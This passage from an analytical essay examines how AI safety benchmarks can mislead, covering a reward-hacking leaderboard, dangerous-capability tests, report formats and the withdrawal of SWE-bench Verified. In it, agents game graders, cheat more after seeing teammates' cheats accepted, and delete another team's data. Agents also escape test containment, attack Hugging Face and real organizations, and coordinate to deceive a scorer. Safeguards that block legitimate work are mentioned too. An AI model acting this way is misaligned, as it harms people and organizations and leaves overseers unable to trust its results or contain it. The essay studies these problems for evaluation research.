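The most obvious danger is false reassurance. A buyer who reads that a model did well on safety tests may skip further checks, and a regulator may inspect the model less. Outside testing may help only partly. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator who sees only part of a system can produce accurate results that the public takes as approval of the whole. The dispute is then over how people use the test, since the test itself isn't at fault.

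It is unclear how often this happens. The studies of bias and refusal tests show that people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a score, but not that buyers do. The researchers who compared the 56 benchmarks say they want to improve safety testing, but acknowledge that people could make the opposite mistake and use their findings to argue against it.

Safety benchmarks also influence what researchers work on. Ren and colleagues give the example of "scalable oversight", research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Researchers often tested their methods on GPQA, the graduate science questions, and QuALITY, a test about long passages of text. Scores on these tests correlated with general capability at 0.78 and 0.89 respectively. According to Ren and colleagues, many of the resulting methods were ways of answering questions better, and some people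 came to use "scalable oversight" to describe work on mathematics.

They also think companies want good publicity and that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. GPQA may measure scientific question-answering accurately, so by Messick's rule the harm comes from treating better scores as progress in supervision.

They advise working on problems that will remain as models grow. That makes sense for researchers with limited time, but a hospital using a model today needs that model's faults fixed, even if next year's model won't have them.

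### A public ranking of cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety testing company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, makes it possible to consider a ranking's effects before they appear. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

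*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance, though the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is not.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a remark that cheating on small tasks is a sign of trouble where more is at stake. Faisal cites some support for this, an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But even if the remark is right, a model that is honest on small tasks may still misbehave when the stakes are higher. For example, an agent might behave well with a storage cache but badly when a large payment depends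 on the result.

A model might also behave differently in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. If a buyer runs agents in teams, a score from agents working alone may badly underestimate cheating. The score could still be accurate for single agents, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of cheating in general.

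If buyers start to prefer models with low scores, developers will have a reason to reduce cheating. They might train models that cheat less everywhere, which would be a benefit. But they might instead produce models that avoid only the kinds of cheating the tracker looks for, or hide it better, and the scores would then overstate the improvement. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble real work.

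A second test could separate real improvement from inflation, as the national assessment does for American schools. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks so that a program, rather than a human inspector or AI judge, can detect when a model takes one. It can't catch a cheat that nobody planted. If a model's cheating falls from 50% to 10% on Gray Swan's tracker but only from 50% to 40% on such a test, most of the improvement probably doesn't carry over beyond the tracker.

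Reports from real use provide another check. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog from the independent evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 reports from public posts, which were sorted by an AI model and have not been verified. Neither collection gives a rate of incidents per task. A model with 200 incidents in 100 million tasks is safer than one with 20 in a million.

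The reports also show that a cheating rate leaves out how much damage each incident does. The AI model rated about 41% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3% as severe. A model that cheats once in 100 runs by deleting a customer's records may be worse than one that cheats ten times by skipping a spelling check.

The tracker could also draw effort away from other dangers. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on another of its benchmarks, which tests whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best on the benchmark for cheating. A company that lets agents read email from strangers might sensibly choose Gemini. If it instead buys the model that cheats least and an attacker hijacks it, the cheating score was still right, but the company used it to judge resistance to hijacking, which the score doesn't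 measure.

Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This gives it a reason to keep developers happy, but it published a score of 62.8% for a major developer's model, so it is evidently willing to report unfavorable results.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge is evidence that a model is less safe, but it may also help a developer sell the model as capable. Publishing such a test can therefore warn people about a dangerous ability and also encourage developers to improve that ability.

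Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) argues that benchmarks can warn of danger, and that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably doing so before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also proposes a broad set of tests of whether AI can do AI research, because AI that improves AI could lead to runaway growth in capability. Governments and companies could prepare only if they saw the results in time. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not releasing it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether it covers the right dangers.

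Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark both informs people about models and acts as an "implicit competition" between their developers, and the case for caution follows from this. They reverse the scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so that a model scores higher by knowing less. This makes the intended goal clear, but anyone can undo the reversal. Developers' incentives also differ by subject. Few customers want a model that knows how to spread a disease, while many would pay for one that finds flaws in software or speeds up AI research.

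Whether publishing a test speeds up these abilities depends partly on why models improve at so many things at once. Epoch AI observes that scores in different subjects are highly correlated and offers two explanations. Developers may be working on each subject separately, for instance by buying training data for it. If so, a new public test of hacking could attract money and data to hacking. Or a general ability may drive most of the scores, in which case hacking would improve anyway and the test would mainly provide a warning. The WMDP results fit the second explanation, since dangerous knowledge increased with general capability, but they would look the same if developers had trained on more of everything.

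Nobody seems to have settled this with an experiment. A developer could come close by training two copies of a model in the same way, but letting only one of the two teams see its model's scores on a test of dangerous abilities. The difference in the models' final abilities would show how much seeing the scores had mattered, but not how the scores affect competition between companies, which may be a larger effect.

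A published test may measure hacking perfectly and still encourage a developer to build a better hacking model. By Messick's rule, that harm would not count against the test's validity. Cizek would ask whether publication was justified, and Shepard would study the harm as a side effect of the testing program. Evaluators could reduce the risk by publishing scores but not questions, or by showing detailed results only to governments and developers. Keeping the questions private would make it harder to train models on them, but developers could still see from the scores whose model did best.

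A low score on such a test may also become misleading after release. Epoch AI points out that testing before release can't set a limit on a model's abilities if the model can improve through practice afterwards. Epoch tests for this by having models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. So far, the models have shown little or no improvement from one game to the next. If that changes, a model could score low on a hacking test and become dangerous within months without any new training.

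Running the tests can do harm too. During ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These attacks came from poor containment rather than a misleading score, so they matter in deciding whether to run the tests but don't count against the tests' validity. Evaluators who build more realistic environments to stop models from recognizing a test will have to make sure that those environments have no working route to the internet.

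## What an evaluation report could say about consequences

Information about how a benchmark has misled people is usually scattered across blog posts, news reports and catalogs of incidents. An evaluation report, meaning any document that presents test results for an AI system, could include it alongside the scores. Several report formats already cover some of it.

### What existing formats cover

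*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes the intended-use section of a model card, where developers list the model's main purposes, its expected users and the uses it isn't designed for, including likely misuse. This information is about the model, not its test scores. A law firm might learn from such a card that a model isn't meant to give legal advice, but not whether the model's result on a law exam is a good reason to buy it.

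Companies' reports on new models sometimes include more, such as OpenAI's warning, without a figure, that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work.

Checklists for benchmarks deal with the scores themselves. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scores 24 benchmarks against them. One criterion gives a benchmark 15 points if its makers explain both how people should and shouldn't use the scores, 10 if they explain only one of these, and none if they don't mention the subject. No criterion covers how people have used a benchmark's scores since its release. The checklist also leaves out retirement, because nobody can assess how well the makers retired a benchmark that is still in use. But makers could publish a retirement plan on the day of release, and a reviewer could score it.

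A checklist can have side effects too. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks that reach a certain score on their assessment, although they warn that the assessment guarantees only minimum quality and can't show that a benchmark suits a particular use. They admit that benchmark makers could game it by meeting only the easy criteria, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is a fair reply if the aim is better documentation, but a poor one if a regulator takes the total score as proof that a benchmark can detect dangerous models.

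The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* is more demanding. Evaluators have to state which decisions the results inform, which results would trigger which actions, and which uses readers should avoid. For example, a developer might write that a score above a certain level on a hacking test would delay a release. The checklist draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Of these, 320 concern reporting and transparency, and only 39 concern monitoring after deployment.

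*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, includes a template with a field for who might be harmed or misrepresented if people misapply the results. Another field covers how the findings might inform audits, regulation or education.

Government testers add cautions to their own results. According to *Evaluation Cards*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, calls its findings "preliminary" and a "partial assessment" of one version of a model at one point in time. Such cautions may stop readers from trusting a score too much in general, but they don't help a buyer decide whether the score is good enough for a particular job.

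### LLJ Cards

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) has a separate section on consequences. An LLJ, or "LLM as judge", is a language model that grades the output of other systems, as on ArenaHard. Its template has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the setting, the criteria, the trial runs, the judge itself and the checks on its scores.

An evaluation report could separate the harm that incorrect results could cause from the harm that could come from using the results to guide decisions. The difference matters under Messick's limiting rule. Suppose a hospital uses an AI judge to choose a program that summarizes patients' records. Patients may suffer because the result is wrong, as when the judge ranks a program first for its smooth summaries even though they leave out allergies. They may also suffer when the judge correctly picks the best program, if the hospital then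 tells its staff to stop reading the full records.

The template also has a question about how the evaluation's social effects compare with those of other methods. Chehbouni and colleagues take this comparison from Messick. It is useful because unintended side effects are hard to predict one by one. The hospital could compare its AI judge with doctors who read 50 summaries, or with ROUGE, an older program that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Chehbouni and colleagues note that large models need far more computing power than ROUGE and so may do more environmental damage. The comparison could also favor the AI judge, since doctors can't treat patients while they are grading summaries.

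It is also useful to decide early whether anyone should evaluate the quality at all, because a team that has already built a judge will be reluctant to conclude that nobody should use it.

But LLJ Cards and the benchmark checklists mostly record predictions, and neither has an entry for effects that people have already observed.

### A short record

A short record could add the missing part. The one that follows is an illustration, assembled from these formats and from measurement theory, and no organization has adopted it. It has eight entries:

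- the intended use of the scores
- uses that the makers advise against
- the effects they expect, good and bad
- alternatives, including not testing
- effects that people have observed
- the likely source of each observed effect: the test, the way people used it, or unknown
- a date for review
- conditions for withdrawing the benchmark

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes that benchmark makers state once the facts about how they built the benchmark, without guessing who will use it. Anyone who plans to rely on the scores then checks whether those facts fit the plan. This is a good answer to makers who may object that they can't foresee what strangers will do with their work.

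They try this on the Oxford trial of language models for medical advice. Doctors wrote the scenarios. When the researchers tested the models alone, they gave the model all the necessary facts of each scenario in a single message and counted its answer as the final decision. A health service that wants to offer patients a chatbot can see that these conditions differ from its own, because patients will describe their own symptoms, may leave some out, will send several messages and will decide for themselves what to do.

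Raman and colleagues also estimated how much each mismatch mattered by treating the fall in accuracy as a sum:

total fall = (loss from patients' wording) + (loss from longer conversations) + (remaining loss)

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the doctors' scenarios. This fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients and to 64% when the conversation ran over several messages. People who used the models named one only 34% of the time. A better benchmark could have revealed the first two drops, which make up about 31 of the 61 percentage points lost. The researchers attribute the rest to what people did with the answers, which no test of the model alone can measure.

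The split is rough, because the first two losses depend on the order in which the researchers made the changes, and the third is whatever was left over. Still, a maker who writes "the model's answer counts as the final decision" has identified the source of the largest loss, even if they never thought about a health service.

Stock phrases are a more serious problem. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) cites a finding that only 14% of AI model cards mention risks, and that 96% of those mentions are identical. If people filled in the record with stock phrases too, readers would learn to skip it.

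In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader effects of their research, and in 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist. In the 2024 version, authors answer yes, no or not applicable when asked whether they discussed "any potential negative societal impacts". The conference encourages them to justify the answer but doesn't require it. An author could truthfully answer yes after writing a sentence that would fit almost any paper.

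Reuel and colleagues did better in *BetterBench*, warning that people might misinterpret their scores and that strict criteria, such as involving subject experts, could put teams with less money and fewer connections at a disadvantage. So a paper written under this kind of requirement can give specific, useful warnings. But one good statement doesn't show what most authors write, or whether Reuel and colleagues would have given these warnings without the requirement.

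The best protection against boilerplate is probably to ask for entries that could turn out to be wrong. An entry such as "Models that have trained on these 12 software projects will score too high" applies to one benchmark, and someone can check it at the next review, whereas "Users should interpret scores with care" is always true.

### SWE-bench Verified from release to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified is a good case for trying out the record because OpenAI published its reasons for both releasing the benchmark and giving it up. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes code from a description of each problem, and hidden tests check the code, as on SWE-bench Pro.

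OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted to track whether its models had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy, a level in its safety rules at the time. It suspected that the original SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI and the makers of the original had 93 software developers check 1,699 of its problems, then filtered out about 68%, mostly because the description was vague or the hidden tests could reject good solutions. The company warned that models had probably trained on the public code and that the benchmark covered too narrow a range of work for anyone to rely on it alone.

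Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same. Engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

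OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or of the original fixes. OpenAI didn't report how many problems the models had memorized, so readers can't work out how much memorization raised the scores.

The record might have looked like this at the two dates. The entries for review and withdrawal are invented, and the rest comes from OpenAI's two posts.

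| Entry | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helping to track whether models reach Medium risk for autonomy | Tracking progress in coding, including in announcements of new models |
| Uses advised against | Relying on this benchmark alone | Measuring the progress of the most capable models |
| Expected effects | Fewer underestimates of coding ability; some scores too high because models trained on the code | Higher scores that increasingly reflect exposure to the problems |
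| Alternatives | The original SWE-bench, or a smaller and easier selection from it | SWE-bench Pro, or privately written tasks |
| Observed effects | None yet | Developers routinely report the score; three companies' models remember some problems; hidden tests reject working code |
| Likely source | None yet | Public source material for the memorization; the tests themselves for the rejected code |
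| Date for review | February 2025, then every six months | August 2026, for the alternatives |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The best score comes within five points of what a model could earn on the sound problems alone | Met |

The withdrawal condition is easy to calculate after the audit. If 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, a model that solved only the others would score 418 ÷ 500, or 83.6%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, so the gap below that ceiling shrank from 8.7 points to 2.7. Even the smaller gap makes the benchmark look more useful than it was, because models sometimes passed problems that they had almost no fair way to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these, worth 6.2 points.

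OpenAI could hardly have found all these faults in 2024. The auditors knew where to look because a strong model kept failing on certain problems. The best result with GPT-4o at the release was 33.2%, so auditors relying on its failures would have had to check more than 330 problems, many of which were just too hard for it. Better models make faulty questions easier to spot, which is a good reason for regular reviews.

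The entry for alternatives needs reviewing as well. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that advice after auditing it too. (The audit found a larger share of faulty tasks than in SWE-bench Verified, but there OpenAI had checked only the hardest problems.)

The record for 2026 contains little about consequences in the strict sense. Models could have memorized the public code even if nobody had reported a score, so memorization need not be an effect of using the test. The benchmark's popularity may have led developers to train on more problems like these, but OpenAI's test couldn't show that. The two posts also don't report whether a misleading score led the company to misjudge a model's risk or a customer to buy the wrong model. An accurate record would mark those entries "unknown", which would at least help researchers see what to study.

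### Withdrawing a benchmark without hiding results

Conditions for withdrawing a benchmark could help people suppress unwelcome results. A developer whose rivals lead on a benchmark might claim that it is harmful. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding benchmark people trust. In this case it published examples of memorized answers from its own model as well as its competitors' models, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely, but other companies may be less open.

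Makers can reduce this risk by writing the conditions before the results come in. They can also withdraw a use without withdrawing the scores. OpenAI objected to measuring the most capable models, but a university could still use the same problems to compare two small models whose training data it controls. Old scores should stay public so that outsiders can check whether the benchmark failed or a company merely started to lose.

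Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows how this can work. The research group labels the benchmark "Flawed" but keeps the page up, and explains that it uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own systems. SWE-bench, the project behind the original benchmark, was still offering all 500 problems for "reliable evaluation" in June 2026. A buyer who looked the benchmark up that month could have found it described as reliable, flawed or obsolete, depending on the website. A shared record would show the buyer that the three organizations disagree and why, without forcing them to agree.

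### Who would fill it in

The 2014 *Standards* divide the work of justifying a test between its developers and its users. For AI benchmarks, at least four groups have to contribute to this work, because none of them sees every effect of using the benchmark.

Benchmark makers know how they chose the questions and what they left out. They can state the intended use, the uses they advise against and the initial conditions for withdrawing the benchmark. They can also post a warning on the benchmark's page when someone finds a serious fault.

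AI developers know what their models trained on and whether a score influenced a release. OpenAI noticed signs of memorization in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, where the model recalled when a later version of the software had introduced a certain setting. Someone who saw only the finished code would have seen a correct answer and no sign of memorization. Reuel and colleagues call preventing contamination a shared responsibility because benchmark makers can put a recognizable marker in their test files but can't force developers to remove files with that marker from the training data.

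Outside evaluators can run the same test on many companies' models and report when their results don't match the companies' own. At present, such comparisons are rarely possible. *Evaluation Cards* examined almost 50,000 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one organization. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these. Some of the differences may come from harmless variations in the settings, but readers often can't tell. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, developers on average gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders gave about 17%.

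Hospitals, employers and regulators see what happens after someone acts on a score. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers preferred notes written with an AI model's help, but the model did not make them better at deciding which patients needed tests for diseases such as malaria. An evaluation that relied on the workers' opinions would have looked encouraging, and evaluators could have corrected it only with the records of who received which test.

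Someone also has to collect these reports in one place. The platform behind *Evaluation Cards* could do this, since it already combines information on 635 benchmarks from several sources. But its field for whether a benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced was empty for all of them. The platform is new and the field relies on volunteers, so it may still be filled in. Even so, the lack of entries suggests that a field for observed effects would also stay empty unless someone is responsible for filling it in.

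The platform also reports that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, equivalent to three of 28 fields. The field may be better documented than this suggests, because the platform had found matching documentation cards for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median therefore reflects gaps in the platform's own collection as well as gaps in what makers wrote.

### The cost to small teams

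Filling in forms takes time, and a three-person university team has less of it than a company. A team that used an AI judge in a new benchmark would have 91 items to complete if it filled in both BetterBench's checklist and LLJ Cards. *Evaluation Cards* notes that people haven't widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand.

Studying a benchmark's faults takes much more work than filling in a form. Checking the original problems for SWE-bench Verified took 5,097 reviews, three per problem. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, which adds at least 828 reviews. If every benchmark needed this much work, only rich companies could publish one. That would strengthen the concentration of power that Branford and Kraft complain about in *The Benchmark Trap*.

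Software can do part of this work. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* describes a system that drafts documentation, and the version that *Evaluation Cards* uses extracts it from papers and online collections, then checks it against those sources. That should work for the intended use and for limitations that the makers have already described. It can't find consequences that nobody has published, such as a hospital having bought the wrong model.

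A fairer rule would require more reporting as more depends on a benchmark's scores. A new benchmark with few users might need only a paragraph giving its intended use, the uses its makers advise against and a contact address. The full record would be necessary once a company uses the scores to decide whether to release a model, or a government uses them to enforce a law. The organization that relies on the scores would then pay for the review. OpenAI could afford to audit a benchmark that it used to track dangerous abilities, and xAI could have paid for a check on how many lies MASK misses before making release depend on the MASK result.

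Companies could avoid the burden of this rule by not admitting that a score affected their decision. Customers wouldn't catch them, though a regulator with access to internal documents might.

### A separate justification by the user

Cizek would instead have whoever uses the scores write a separate justification for that use. Under this plan, the makers of SWE-bench Verified would have documented its coding problems and the faults in them. OpenAI would have written its own defense of using the scores to track risk, and a city that wanted to buy a coding assistant would have written another for that purpose.

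The plan has advantages because the city, unlike the makers, knows what software it maintains, how much damage a mistake would do and what else it could buy. Two users can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either being wrong, and a single record with one verdict would hide that difference.

However, the user often has the most to gain from a favorable answer, as xAI did with its own limit on dishonesty. A city also can't find out by itself whether a model has memorized the problems. It needs evidence from developers and outside evaluators, who have no reason to send it to every buyer separately.

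Keeping justifications private would also prevent users from learning from each other's experience. Suppose 20 cities buy the same assistant because of its high score, and each finds that it breaks old software. If none of them publishes this finding, a twenty-first city that relies on the score will make the same mistake.

Raman and colleagues propose a method that comes close to combining the two approaches. In their example, one side of a table lists the makers' facts about the benchmark, and the other gives one user's judgment of whether those facts hold for a planned use. This keeps Cizek's two questions separate while letting readers see both answers together. The entry for observed effects would add what the method lacks, a way for the makers and the next user to learn about that user's later experience.

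We do not yet know whether people would read such a record or change a decision because of it. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes another reporting format, recommends measuring both how much effort reports take to write and how well readers understand them. Researchers could give three groups of buyers the same benchmark scores, with nothing else for the first group, the shared record for the second, and a justification written by an earlier user for the third. Each buyer would then say which of ten possible uses the scores support, and experts would mark the answers.

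An experiment like this would take a few weeks but would test only understanding. *EvalCards* also calls for longer pilots to test whether reports stay usable as people update them. A pilot for SWE-bench Verified would have had to run for a year and a half to reach the point when the warnings mattered most.
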